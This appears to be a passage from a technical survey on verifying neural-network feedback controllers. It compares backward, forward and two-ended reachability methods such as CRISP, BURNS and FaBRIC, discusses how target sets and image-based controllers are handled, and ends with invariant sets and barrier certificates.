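| Attitude, 3 × 32 | Zero volume (558 s) | 1.31 (18,041 s) | 6.86 (5,297 s) | 4.05 (13,828 s) |
| Attitude, 3 × 64 | Failed | 1.31 (18,528 s) | 6.68 (5,724 s) | 4.47 (14,280 s) |
| Attitude, 3 × 128 | Failed | 1.31 (17,834 s) | 6.83 (5,401 s) | 4.05 (13,455 s) |

On TORA, BURNS gave the largest sets, 1.2 to 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, but took about four times as long. On the other two systems, BURNS found no usable set, while the three new methods always returned a certified one. CRISP's set was the largest of the three in every case except the largest Unicycle policy, where CLEAN's was nearly twice as large. SHARP took about five hours on each attitude policy because of its repeated forward analyses.

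Akinwande and colleagues attribute BURNS's trouble with the attitude system largely to sampling. BURNS samples the whole six-dimensional operating domain, and memory limited it to 50 million samples. On average, only 0.06 of those would fall in a region the size of CRISP's best set. The true must-set may be considerably larger than CRISP's best set, but the calculation shows why sampling from a much smaller outer box helps.

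The BURNS results come from Akinwande and colleagues' own reimplementation of the algorithm. They gave it a coarser model of the attitude plant because it timed out with the finer one, and they reported the best of ten attempts. If each attempt produced a single ball, the comparison understates what a union of balls could cover. The first two TORA entries for BURNS are identical to the hundredth of a second, which may be a copying error. Akinwande and colleagues did not run a separate forward check on BURNS's sets, relying instead on the algorithm's soundness proof.

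The certified sets are small compared with the goals. The attitude goal has a volume of 1, and CRISP's best set has 0.07 per cent of that, although this corresponds to sides about 0.3 times as long in each of the six dimensions. Without the volumes of the true must-sets, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method's approximation and how much from the must-sets themselves being smaller than the goals. A larger set also isn't necessarily more useful, because the inner set can complete a proof only if it contains either the starting states or the states where a forward search ends.

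### Correcting a network that would miss

If the must-set doesn't cover all the starts, engineers may still be able to correct the network's commands. Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, study loops of the form

x' = f(x) + C·u(x) + B·v

where C and B are fixed matrices, u(x) is the network's output and v is a correction that an optimiser chooses at each step. Their backward set contains the states from which some sequence of corrections leads to the target. This makes it closer to a backreachable set than to a must-set, and membership doesn't mean that the network would reach the goal unaided.

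Suppose the optimiser can add a correction v between −0.5 and 0.5 to the hand-solved loop, so that x' = −|x| + v + e. To keep the next state in the goal under every disturbance e, it must choose v so that −|x| + v lies in [−1.8, −1.2]. It can do this whenever 0.7 ≤ |x| ≤ 2.3, a wider range than the must-set's 1.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.8.

In Zhang and colleagues' disturbance-free systems, linearisation error acts as a disturbance would. They replace the nonlinear plant with a linear model around one point, bound the resulting error, and shrink the target by that bound. A correction that takes the linear model into the shrunken target also takes the real plant into the original one. The error bound is tighter over a small region, so they first compute an outer set and linearise at the centre of the box around it.

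Each backward set is represented as a union of constrained zonotopes, which are hybrid zonotopes without the binary variables. Each constrained zonotope is convex and belongs to a single activation pattern of the network. Their number can grow rapidly with the number of steps, so the tool can keep a well-spread selection and discard the rest. Discarding them is safe for an inner set because it only removes certified states, but it would make an outer set unsound.

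The backward calculation also provides a route to the goal, because each piece comes from a parent piece one step closer to the target. At every step, the optimiser finds the smallest correction that takes the current state into the parent piece. This problem is convex because the network's output at the current state is already known.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simple car that moves at constant speed and steers by changing its heading. The policy had two hidden layers of five neurons. They sampled starts from the three-step inner set, and all the corrected runs reached the target. In a ten-step example, the policy missed the target without corrections and reached it with them. The numbers listed for that example can't all be right, because ten steps of length 0.1 cover a distance of at most 1 and the listed start is at least 1.9 from the target.

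### Training a controller to follow backward sets

Inner backward sets can also guide the training of a new controller. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) begin with a planned path from the initial set to the target. They work backward along it to compute a sequence of zonotopes Λ₀, Λ₁, …, Λ_N that avoid the unsafe set, with Λ_N inside the target. From every state in Λₖ, some permitted input takes the system into Λₖ₊₁ whatever the disturbance.

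An optimiser could find these inputs while the machine is running, but doing so may be too slow for real-time control. The optimiser also works only in states from which some input leads into the next set. Xu and colleagues therefore train a network to drive each state in Λₖ towards the centre of the next set. The network's architecture keeps its commands within the permitted limits and makes it return the planned input whenever the state is exactly on the path.

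The zonotopes guarantee that a suitable input exists, but the trained network may choose a different one. Xu and colleagues therefore evaluate the network with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test runs to bound the probability that a new run from the same distribution will fail. This guarantee is weaker than that of a must-set, which covers every starting state and every disturbance.

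The same zonotopes could support a full proof. A verifier would have to show, for each k, that the trained network takes every state in Λₖ into Λₖ₊₁ under every disturbance. If all N checks passed, every state in Λ₀ would reach the target. Each check covers one step from a known set, so approximation errors would not accumulate over the horizon. But a single state near the edge of one zonotope could make a check fail, even if the network took all the others into the next zonotope.

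## Searching from both ends

Forward and backward searches both tend to lose precision as they get longer, so a search from both ends runs each for only part of the horizon. The verifier searches forward from the initial set for F steps and backward from the target set for B steps, with F + B = T, and compares the results at step F.

The rotating system from the discussion of forward search shows how this can help. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and each new upright box is √2 times as wide as the last. Suppose the system starts in a square of width 0.2 centred on (2, 0), and the unsafe set is a square of the same width centred on (0.7, 0). Eight turns bring every state back to where it started, so the system is safe at step 8. A forward search with boxes can't prove this, because its box for step 8 is 16 times as wide as the initial square, extends from 0.4 to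 3.6 along the first axis, and covers the unsafe set. A backward search fails too, because its eight-step box extends from −0.9 to 2.3 along the same axis and covers the initial square.

With F = B = 4, each box grows by only a factor of four. Along the first axis, the forward box for step 4 extends from −2.4 to −1.6 and the four-step backward box from −1.1 to −0.3. They don't touch, so no run is in the unsafe set at step 8. The verifier also has to check the other steps, and they all pass. Symbolic propagation would also solve this example, but it would have to follow all eight steps in one calculation.

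### The FaBRIC strategy

Akinwande and colleagues apply the idea to neural feedback loops in FaBRIC, short for Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification. It combines a forward analysis based on OvertPoly's enclosures with a backward analysis that uses DRiPy for outer sets and CRISP for inner ones.

Let P(t) be the tool's outer approximation of the forward reachable set R(t), and let Q(j) be its outer approximation of may(A, j), the states from which some disturbance leads to the unsafe set A in j steps. To prove the avoid property, FaBRIC does the following:

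1. It computes P(0), P(1), …, P(F) from the initial set.
2. It computes Q(0), Q(1), …, Q(B) from the unsafe set and takes their union, U.
3. It checks that none of the F + 1 forward sets touches A.
4. It checks that P(F) doesn't touch U.

If both checks succeed, the system avoids A at every step up to T. If either fails, the result is inconclusive.

For a goal set G, the tool needs P(F) and an inner approximation of must(G, B), the set of states from which every disturbance leads to G in B steps. If P(F) lies inside that approximation, every run reaches the goal, because every run is in P(F) at step F and in G exactly B steps later.

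All the runs are then in G at the same step, so the rule proves the common-time property. A looser rule would only require P(F) to lie inside the union of the must-sets for 0 to B steps. Every run would still reach the goal, but two runs from the same start could arrive at different times.

### Why the avoidance rule is sound

Suppose both checks succeeded, but a permitted run x₀, x₁, …, x_T from the initial set is in A at some step k.

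If k is at most F, then x_k is in P(k), because P(k) contains every state the system can occupy at step k. P(k) therefore intersects A, which contradicts the check on the forward sets.

If k is greater than F, let j = k − F, which is between 1 and B. The state x_F is in P(F). The run then goes from x_F into A in j steps, so x_F is in may(A, j) and therefore in Q(j), which is part of U. P(F) and U both contain x_F, which contradicts the check at the meeting point. No permitted run can be in A at any step, so the avoid property holds.

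The argument for steps after F requires Q(j) for every j from 1 to B. Suppose a cart starts between 0 and 0.5 metres and moves one metre to the right at each step. The unsafe stretch is from 2 to 2.5 metres. With F = 1 and B = 2, the forward sets are [0, 0.5] and [1, 1.5], and both miss the unsafe stretch. The backward sets are [1, 1.5] for one step and [0, 0.5] for two. If a tool left out the one-step set, it would find no overlap with the forward set at step 1 and would call the cart safe, even though the cart is in the unsafe stretch at step 2 and has left it by step 3.

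If the unsafe set moves over time, each backward set Q(j) must contain the states that lead in j steps to the unsafe set as it is at step F + j.

The proof also assumes that the backward tool misses no run. DRiPy covers only states inside the operating domain D, so it could miss a run that leaves D after step F and then enters A. A complete proof must therefore show that the runs stay in D from step F until they could enter A. This matters for the model car, whose listed initial speeds lie outside its domain. The car would have to slow to within the domain's speed limits by step F and then stay within them.

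Akinwande and colleagues had outlined the strategy in January 2026 under the name FaBRe, but their avoidance rule was less exact. It required the forward and backward sets to be disjoint at all steps from 1 to T without specifying which sets to compare. They also defined backward sets only as must-sets, which are not enough for avoidance. In the disturbed hand-solved loop, for example, the state 1 can lead to the unsafe set but is not in its must-set. The error was only in the definition. The proposed calculation lets the solver choose the disturbance, so it produces a box around the may-set.

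### Why most of the steps go forward

A forward query and a backward query use the same constraints for the plant and the network. The forward query starts from a known set of current states, which is often small. The backward query requires only that the next state be in the target, so it may have to start with the whole operating domain, where more neurons can be unstable. DRiPy then repeats the query for up to ten rounds. Reach properties need still more computation because each candidate for the inner set has to pass a forward analysis.

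Akinwande and colleagues describe the forward problem as implicitly encoded within the backward one. They therefore expect F to be larger than B, and in their tests F is always at least 0.75T:

| System | T | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Model car (Unicycle) | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Attitude control | 10 | 8 | 2 |

They divide the cart's forward part into symbolic blocks of ten and five steps, and the car's into four blocks of ten and one of seven. They chose these splits by hand and leave automatic selection to future work.

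The dynamics can also favour a long forward search. In the loop x' = x/2, forward sets halve in width at each step and backward sets double, and existing approximation errors scale with them. A controller that draws states together towards a goal often has this effect. More backward steps may help when runs spread apart, as they do for Rober and colleagues' robot, which passes an obstacle on either side.

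Once a tool has the backward sets for an avoid property, moving the meeting point later takes little extra computation. Changing the split from 15 forward and 5 backward steps to 16 and 4 requires one more forward step, and the tool can drop the five-step backward set. Moving the meeting point earlier requires a new backward set, which usually takes longer to compute.

### Results against forward-only analysis

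Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with the same forward analysis run over the whole horizon. One forward-only run can check both the reach and avoid properties, but FaBRIC has to compute different backward sets for each. The table shows the times in seconds, and the last column is the sum of the two FaBRIC times.

| System and policy | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, both |
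|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

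On the cart, FaBRIC was slower for each property and took about eight times as long for both. On the car, it was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster for a single property and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for both. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster for the avoid property but 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for the reach property, and checking both took roughly twice as long as the forward-only run. FaBRIC saved time on the full specification only for the car. The figures for both properties add the two separate times, which may overstate the total because a tool could compute the forward part once and use it for both.

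The gain on the car is surprisingly large, since FaBRIC replaced only three of the 50 forward steps. If both methods computed the first 47 steps identically, the last three must have taken at least 77 per cent of the forward-only time for every policy. The length of the last block may explain this. A forward search in blocks of ten ends with a ten-step optimisation problem, while FaBRIC's forward part ends with a seven-step one. Akinwande and colleagues could test this by ending the forward-only search with blocks of seven and three steps. If that were nearly as fast as FaBRIC, most of the gain would come from the shorter blocks rather than from searching backward.

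The cart is a weak test of the strategy. The unsafe set lies within 0.29 of the origin in the position-velocity plane. The cart starts at least 0.84 from the origin, and the rotating weight can bring it closer by at most 0.01 per step. The avoid property therefore holds for 20 steps under any policy.

The cart's reach property fails for every policy under the listed settings. The goal requires a position of at least 0.5 and a velocity of at least −0.5, but the cart starts with a velocity between −0.7 and −0.6. While its position is 0.5 or more, the spring lowers the velocity by at least 0.05 per step and the weight can raise it by at most 0.01. The cart is therefore still moving left too fast when it leaves the goal's range of positions. It would have to turn round and come back, but half the spring's cycle takes about three seconds and the horizon is two. Even with the strongest permitted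 push from the weight, the cart is still moving left at step 20. The published comparison lists times but no verdicts, so the reach times may only measure how long it took to compute the sets. The listed settings may also contain a misprint.

The choice of forward tool can matter more than the split. In Akinwande and colleagues' later tests on a competition version of the car, CLIPPER was about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly, a larger gain than any from FaBRIC. FaBRIC's rules would work with CLIPPER's forward sets too, but the backward steps would save less time because the forward search is faster. Engineers could also replace the backward tools. For a policy with Bernstein activations, Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS provides both the inner and the outer sets that FaBRIC needs.

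### Using one search to restrict the other

FaBRIC computes its forward and backward sets independently and then compares them. A verifier can instead use the forward sets to restrict the backward search.

In the hand-solved loop, the initial set is [−0.5, 0.5] and the unsafe set is [−2, −1]. With F = B = 1, the forward set at step 1 is [−0.5, 0]. The smallest box around the states that lead to the unsafe set in one step is [−2, 2]. The two sets overlap, so the comparison is inconclusive even though the loop is safe.

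Now let the backward query cover only the states in [−0.5, 0]. The neuron outputs 0 throughout this interval, so the next state equals x and is at least −0.5. No state in the interval leads to the unsafe set, so the solver finds the query infeasible. Together with the checks on steps 0 and 1, this proves the loop safe for two steps. Forward search alone also solves this case, because the forward set at step 2 is [−0.5, 0] again.

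With a small change to the example, each search fails on its own. Suppose the loop can start in either [−3, −2.5] or [−0.5, 0.5], the horizon is one step, and each tool reports a single box. After one step, the state is in [−3, −2.5] or [−0.5, 0]. The forward box is [−3, 0], which contains the unsafe set. The backward box is still [−2, 2], which contains one of the two starting intervals. But if the backward query is restricted to the box around the initial set, [−3, 0.5], it returns [−2, −1]. This touches neither starting interval, so the loop is safe. A forward search that followed the two starting intervals separately would also prove this.

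Restriction is sound because any run from the initial set to the target is, at each step, in both the forward set and the backward set for that step. The verifier can therefore discard any state outside either set without losing a real run to the target.

Researchers who analyse computer programs have alternated forward and backward searches for decades. *Inductive Program Synthesis via Iterative Forward-Backward Abstract Interpretation* (2023) credits the method to Cousot and Cousot (1992). Each pass works inside the sets left by the previous one, so the sets never grow, and the passes stop when the sets no longer change. The result is an outer approximation of the states that the program can reach and that can still lead to a chosen final state.

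*Combining Forward and Backward Abstract Interpretation of Horn Clauses* (2017) applies this to programs written as logical rules, and proves that the target is unreachable if any pass returns an empty set. Either direction can go first. An analyst can also start with a coarse backward pass that only identifies the parts of the program relevant to the target, then use a more precise method in later passes.

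Constraint solvers can combine forward and backward reasoning within a single problem. In the unrolled formula of bounded model checking, constraints on the initial set narrow the possible states at later steps, and constraints on the target narrow them at earlier steps. According to *Constraint-based reachability* (2013), a solver that repeats this kind of narrowing can deduce facts that neither a purely forward nor a purely backward analysis can.

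For neural feedback loops, Akinwande and colleagues cite *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses both forward and backward analysis for domain refinement in loops with linear plants. Domain refinement is the technique behind DRIP, and with a forward set it can start from a smaller region than the whole operating domain.

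Restricting the search could also help find inner sets. In the disturbed hand-solved loop with [−2, −1] as the goal, CLEAN could propose a box around either piece of the must-set, but only the one near [−1.8, −1.2] was useful for a longer run. A tool that searched only inside the forward sets for later steps could propose only that box.

Zhang and Xu use a backward set to restrict a forward search. They first find the initial states from which their two carts reach the unsafe region, then compute forward sets from those states alone. These forward sets show where the unsafe runs pass at steps 2 to 5.

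A restricted backward set is valid only for the initial set used to restrict it, so engineers can't reuse it after changing the initial set. The verifier also has to finish one search before using its results in the other, whereas FaBRIC's two searches can run at the same time.

### How far the analogy with graph search holds

Searching from both ends is a standard way to find a route through a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges. If each step leads to ten new nodes and the shortest route has six edges, a search from one end may visit about a million nodes. Searching three edges deep from each end visits about two thousand. When both searches have found the same node, joining the two half-routes there gives a complete route.

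A set-based search can keep one box per step, so the number of boxes doesn't have to multiply in this way. A shorter search still saves computation if the verifier encodes several steps in one mixed-integer program, since each step adds either-or choices. It also reduces accumulated error, like that in the rotating system. An ordinary graph search doesn't have this problem.

FaBRIC's forward and backward searches meet near the target because backward steps take longer than forward steps in a neural feedback loop. In a graph, it often makes sense for the two searches to meet near the middle, since following an edge backward usually takes about as much computation as following it forward.

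Set-based searches also lack an exact meeting point. A forward and a backward outer approximation can overlap even if no state in the overlap lies on a run from the initial set to the target. This happened in the hand-solved loop, where [−0.5, 0] overlapped [−2, 2]. If the sets were exact, every shared state would lie on such a run. The same is true of any state shared by inner approximations of the forward set and the may-set.

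Simulating from a state in the overlap tests only the part of a possible run after that state. If the simulation ends in the unsafe set, the verifier still has to show that the system can reach the simulation's starting state from the initial set. It can do so by solving the unrolled formula with an added constraint that the state at step F lies in the overlap. If the forward sets have ruled out violations up to step F, this constraint excludes no real violation, because any later violation must pass through the overlap.

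## Choosing the target set and knowing what it leaves out

Forward, backward and two-ended searches all take the target set as given, so none of them can detect that it is wrong. Whoever specifies the set has to make it match the real hazard and express it in a form the solver can use.

### What a solver needs

A verifier must be able to tell from the state alone whether the system is in the target set. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) introduced the emergency-braking benchmark that CLIPPER partly solved. Its state has two variables, the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the car's speed v, so hitting the obstacle is the set d ≤ 0. The target set can't include being hit by a car from behind, because d and v don't determine whether that has happened. To cover that hazard, engineers would have to add the position and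 speed of the car behind to the state, and each extra variable makes the analysis harder.

Many solvers accept only sets with flat sides, but hazards often have curved boundaries. If two aircraft must stay 500 feet apart horizontally, the unsafe relative positions form a disc. A polygon that replaces the disc must enclose it, because a polygon inside the disc would leave out some unsafe positions. The smallest square around the disc has 27 per cent more area, and a run that enters a corner of the square but stays outside the disc causes a false alarm. A polygon with more sides fits more closely, but each side adds a constraint. For a goal set, the polygon must lie inside the true set so that every state in it counts as a success.

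Backward search also needs a bounded operating domain, and the unsafe set may extend beyond it. In a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the state consists of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error, and every state with |p| > 10 metres is unsafe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analyses only positions from −11 to 11 metres, which leaves a one-metre strip of unsafe states on each side. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves at most 0.25 metres in each 0.05-second time step, so it can't cross the strip in one step. But the domain also ends at heading errors of 30 degrees, and an aircraft could turn further than that while still on the runway. A complete proof has to rule out such an exit or count it as unsafe.

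### Missing, empty and oversized sets

Leaving a hazard out of the unsafe set makes a "safe" verdict easier to obtain. The braking benchmark's unsafe set covers collisions with the obstacle but not needless stops. A policy that brakes fully in every state would pass from every starting state where any policy can pass, even though the car would be useless. The benchmark's goal set, v ≤ 0, doesn't rule out this policy, because constant braking reaches it too.

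If the unsafe set is empty, R(t) ∩ A is empty whatever R(t) contains, so every policy passes. An engineer could accidentally cause this by swapping the inequality signs and entering the unsafe set of the hand-solved loop as x ≥ −1 and x ≤ −2, which no state satisfies. The verifier would then pass even the policy that always outputs −1.5, which takes every initial state into the intended unsafe set, [−2, −1]. A solver can catch this mistake by searching for a state in the set before the analysis starts. Engineers can also run the verifier on a policy known to be dangerous and confirm that the policy fails.

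An oversized unsafe set won't make the check pass an unsafe loop, but it can make a proof impossible. If the engineer adds a margin to [−2, −1] and enters [−2, −0.4], the initial state −0.5 is already inside the set and the check fails, although the loop is as safe as before. Enlarging the set does no harm if no safe run enters the added states. The braking benchmark counts every d ≤ 0 as unsafe because a car at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres per step and could jump over a thin band next to the obstacle.

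### Unsafe sets that move

When an obstacle moves, the unsafe set A(t) depends on the step t. Suppose a cart starts between 0 and 0.5 metres and moves one metre to the right at each step, and a barrier blocks the stretch from 2 to 2.5 metres at step 3 only. The cart is in that stretch at step 2 and beyond it at step 3, so it is safe. A fixed unsafe set containing every position the barrier ever occupies would cause a false alarm at step 2.

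Backward search takes more computation when the target moves. With a fixed unsafe set, the verifier steps back T times and can use the results for every arrival time. With a moving unsafe set, it may need a separate chain of backward sets for each arrival time, which for T = 20 means 210 backward steps instead of 20. The verifier can avoid this repetition by starting with the unsafe set at step T and working backward, at each step computing the predecessors of the current set and adding that step's unsafe set. This takes only T backward steps, but the set becomes a union of many pieces, and enclosing them in one box would include safe states.

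Defining A(t) also requires knowing where the obstacle will be. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained a drone controller to avoid moving obstacles, but the obstacles followed known dynamics. If a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, the possible positions after four seconds fill a disc with a radius of 6 metres, and the whole disc has to count as unsafe. Since A(t) can't depend on what the car does, it also can't account for a pedestrian who steps out of the way. Engineers can model this reaction by adding the pedestrian's position to the state, but that makes the verification problem larger.

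### When the controller reads images

Some policies take camera images as input, but the hazard is still a set of physical states, such as those in which an aircraft is off the runway. To connect the two, the verifier needs a model of the images the camera could produce in each state. Nobody knows how to define "all images that look like this runway" with a list of inequalities. Many researchers had instead tested networks against small changes to individual pixels, but Katz and colleagues point out that this misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

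Katz and colleagues generated the images by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images. For training, they collected 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft at different positions and headings, and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The generator takes the two state variables and two latent variables as inputs. The latent variables account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.

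The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so Katz and colleagues joined the two networks into one. The joint network computes a steering command from four numbers. A verifier can treat it much like any state-based policy, with the latent variables as a disturbance.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values, and these bounds determined which cells the aircraft could enter next. They then marked the cells off the runway as unsafe, along with every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one. The unmarked cells were safe, and they included every position on the runway when the heading error was reasonably small.

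### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues found two sources of error in this method. The first is that it bounds the steering angle separately from the state, as plain interval arithmetic does. They removed much of this error by composition, which means analysing the plant dynamics together with the generator and the controller. The second is that the method rounds outward to whole cells after every step. They reduced this error by unrolling two or three steps and rounding only at the end.

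On the taxiing benchmark, all the methods showed that the aircraft settles near the centreline. The final reachable set had 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and two-step unrolling. Adding unrolling increased the computation from 51 machine-hours to about 3,955.

Rounding was a much bigger problem in the braking benchmark, where each cell covers 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The model car slows down even when the network doesn't brake, so a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 metres per second would stop within 3 centimetres. But if it starts at the edge of its cell closest to the obstacle, it can cross into the next one, and the method then treats every state in that cell as reachable. A single step may also reduce the speed by less than the range of speeds a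 cell covers. The calculated set can therefore advance one cell at a time until it reaches the obstacle.

Single-step analysis proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Two-step unrolling proved 384 safe and three-step unrolling 2,669. Simulations found failures in 3,463 others, which left 39 per cent undecided. Cai and colleagues also tested slower controllers. With 10 decisions a second instead of 20, three-step unrolling left 7.4 per cent of cells undecided, and with five a second it left 3.5 per cent. Those proofs apply only to the slower controllers, which failed from slightly more cells in simulation.

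*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* reports a verdict for every cell of the benchmark at the original 20 decisions a second, including those that CLIPPER left undecided. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in 3,464. The procedure simulates each cell first, tries forward analysis if no run fails, and then uses methods that need more computation. Its last stage combines forward and backward sets, as FaBRIC does, and verified 3,774 of the safe cells, more than all the other methods together. The analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours.

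Most of the failures have little to do with the network. Full braking slows the model car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from speed v takes about v²/15.9 metres, or 57 metres from top speed. In about 32 per cent of the benchmark's starting states, the car is too close and too fast for any policy to stop it in time. By comparison, 35 per cent of the grid's cells fail, where a cell counts as failing if at least one sampled run from it fails.

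### What an image model leaves out

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. The network could respond in any way to a camera image that the generator can't produce, and the proof would still hold for the modelled system.

Katz and colleagues estimated how much their generator missed by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This showed that one candidate generator had learned to draw only the stretches between centreline dashes. But the method compares generated images with the training set, so it can't detect the omission of weather or times of day that the training set also lacks.

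The choice of latent values also affects what the target set leaves out. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with two latent variables between −1 and 1 but verified only values between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the edge often produced defective images. The smaller range covers 64 per cent of the original area. For the greyscale braking benchmark, Cai and colleagues list four latent variables that follow a standard normal distribution, but they verified only values between −0.01 and 0.01. Fewer than one in 200 million random draws from that distribution would have all four values in this range. How many images this excludes depends on how much the latent variables change the generator's output. The later verdict on all 10,000 cells uses the same range.

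What a proof covers is easier to judge if the latent variables have a physical meaning. For the colour version of the benchmark, *Stochastic World Models* trains an image model with one latent variable, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The analysis lets the sun's height change at every step, which is unrealistic but sound because the permitted sequences include those with a constant height. The procedure proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825.

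These colour results also have limits. They use a simpler network to estimate distance than the original benchmark does, because the benchmark's network is harder to verify. The training images come from a driving simulator, and no theorem bounds the difference between the image model and a real camera.

Geometry can sometimes replace a learned generator. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a state-to-image mapping that a verifier can bound, and they represent uncertainty as geometric changes to the image. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), earlier geometric bounds work well in structured settings such as runways and lanes but poorly elsewhere.

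### Forbidding actions instead of states

Without a model of the dynamics, engineers can't compute which states lead to a collision. But a verifier can still check single decisions, given a region X of network inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs.

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that scores three actions, forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂), and takes the one with the highest score. X contains the sensor readings close to those for an obstacle directly ahead, where the robot must not choose forward. The forbidden outputs are therefore those with y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂), but the survey prints the safe condition, max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, as Y. With that set, a verifier would reject a robot that turns away and pass one that always drives into the obstacle.

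As with ACAS Xu, passing such a check doesn't guarantee that the closed loop is safe. Suppose the rule for the hand-solved loop forbids outputs below −1 in states between −0.5 and 0.5. The loop's own policy passes, but so does a policy that always outputs −0.6, which takes the state from 0 to −0.6 and then to −1.2, inside the unsafe set. The rule can also forbid a harmless action, such as an output of −4 in state 0.5, which takes the state to −3.5, outside the unsafe set.

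Engineers also have to think of each dangerous situation themselves, because there is no backward search to find the states that lead to a collision. In return, the check needs only one pass through the network, and standard network verifiers can run it directly.

### From T steps to every later step

A bounded proof can sometimes cover all later steps. The forward search of the hand-solved loop could stop after one step because the set it reached, [−0.5, 0], lies inside the initial set.

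The same argument works if the system returns to its initial set after several steps. Suppose an outer approximation of R(k) lies inside I, and the outer approximations for steps 0 to k − 1 all miss A. At step k the system is in I again, so the same proof covers the next k steps, and so on. The initial set doesn't have to be invariant. In the rotating system, a square centred on (2, 0) leaves its starting position after one step and returns after eight. The verifier has to check the seven steps in between, because the system could pass through A on the way. The argument also assumes that the policy, the plant and the unsafe set stay the same.

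Rounding can make the argument fail if the system returns exactly to the initial set I, as the rotating square does, because the computed set would then extend slightly beyond I. Controllers that bring states closer together leave more room for error.

Another way to extend a bounded proof is to choose an invariant set as the target. If every run enters a safe invariant set by step T and avoids A until then, it always avoids A. Checking that the set is invariant requires only one forward step from it. In the taxiing benchmark, Katz and colleagues found that the reachable cells stopped changing after 16 seconds. The aircraft therefore stays near the centreline from then on, as long as the camera produces only images that the generator can also produce.

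Some loops have no useful invariant set. If a disturbance of up to 0.2 acts on the hand-solved loop, it can increase the magnitude of the state by 0.2 at every step, so the state can eventually leave any bounded set. A bounded check can still prove the avoid property for T = 2.

In other problems, a longer horizon would add nothing because the current one already covers the whole task. The model car in the braking benchmark loses at least 2.53 metres per second every second, even when the network doesn't brake. So from 30 metres per second it stops within 238 steps, which is the horizon *Stochastic World Models* uses.

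### The objection to bounded horizons

Many machines have to stay safe for as long as they run. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object that reachability tools usually give guarantees only for bounded horizons and slow down sharply as horizons grow. They propose splitting the work between a network verifier, which proves a property of the network alone, and a theorem prover, which checks a proof that any controller with this property keeps the system safe forever.

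Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed w changes by at most 1, and the car's new position is p' = p + v + w', where v is its velocity and w' is the new wind speed. A sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s' and the previous reading s, and outputs a change c in velocity. It must satisfy

|c + 2s' − s| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s'| ≤ 3.25

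To see why this is enough, write the position one step later as

p'' = p' + (v + c) + w''

Since v = p' − p − w', this becomes

p'' = 2p' − p + c + (w'' − w')

The network's property means that c is within 1.25 of s − 2s'. Replacing the sensor readings with true positions adds an error of at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, so c is within 2 of p − 2p'. The position terms cancel, and the change in the wind adds at most 1, so |p''| < 3. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25 of the centre, and the same argument applies to the next step. If the car's first two positions are within 3 units of the centre, it stays within 3 units forever.

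Daggitt and colleagues say that existing reachability tools would not help to prove this. One difficulty is that the wind speed has no limit, so no bounded set of states is invariant. A change of variables that uses q = p + v + w, the next position if the wind doesn't change, avoids this difficulty. The set with |p| < 3, |q| < 2 and |s − p| ≤ 0.25 is bounded and invariant. A reachability tool could check it in one step, but finding such a set is harder.

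### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set with a function. In discrete time, a function B is a barrier certificate if it satisfies three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I

B(x) > 0 for every x in A

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every possible next state x'

Every run starts where B is zero or negative and cannot enter the region where B is positive, so it never reaches A. For the hand-solved loop, B(x) = |x| − 0.75 works because it is at most −0.25 on the initial set, is at least 0.25 on the unsafe set, and stays constant from one step to the next.

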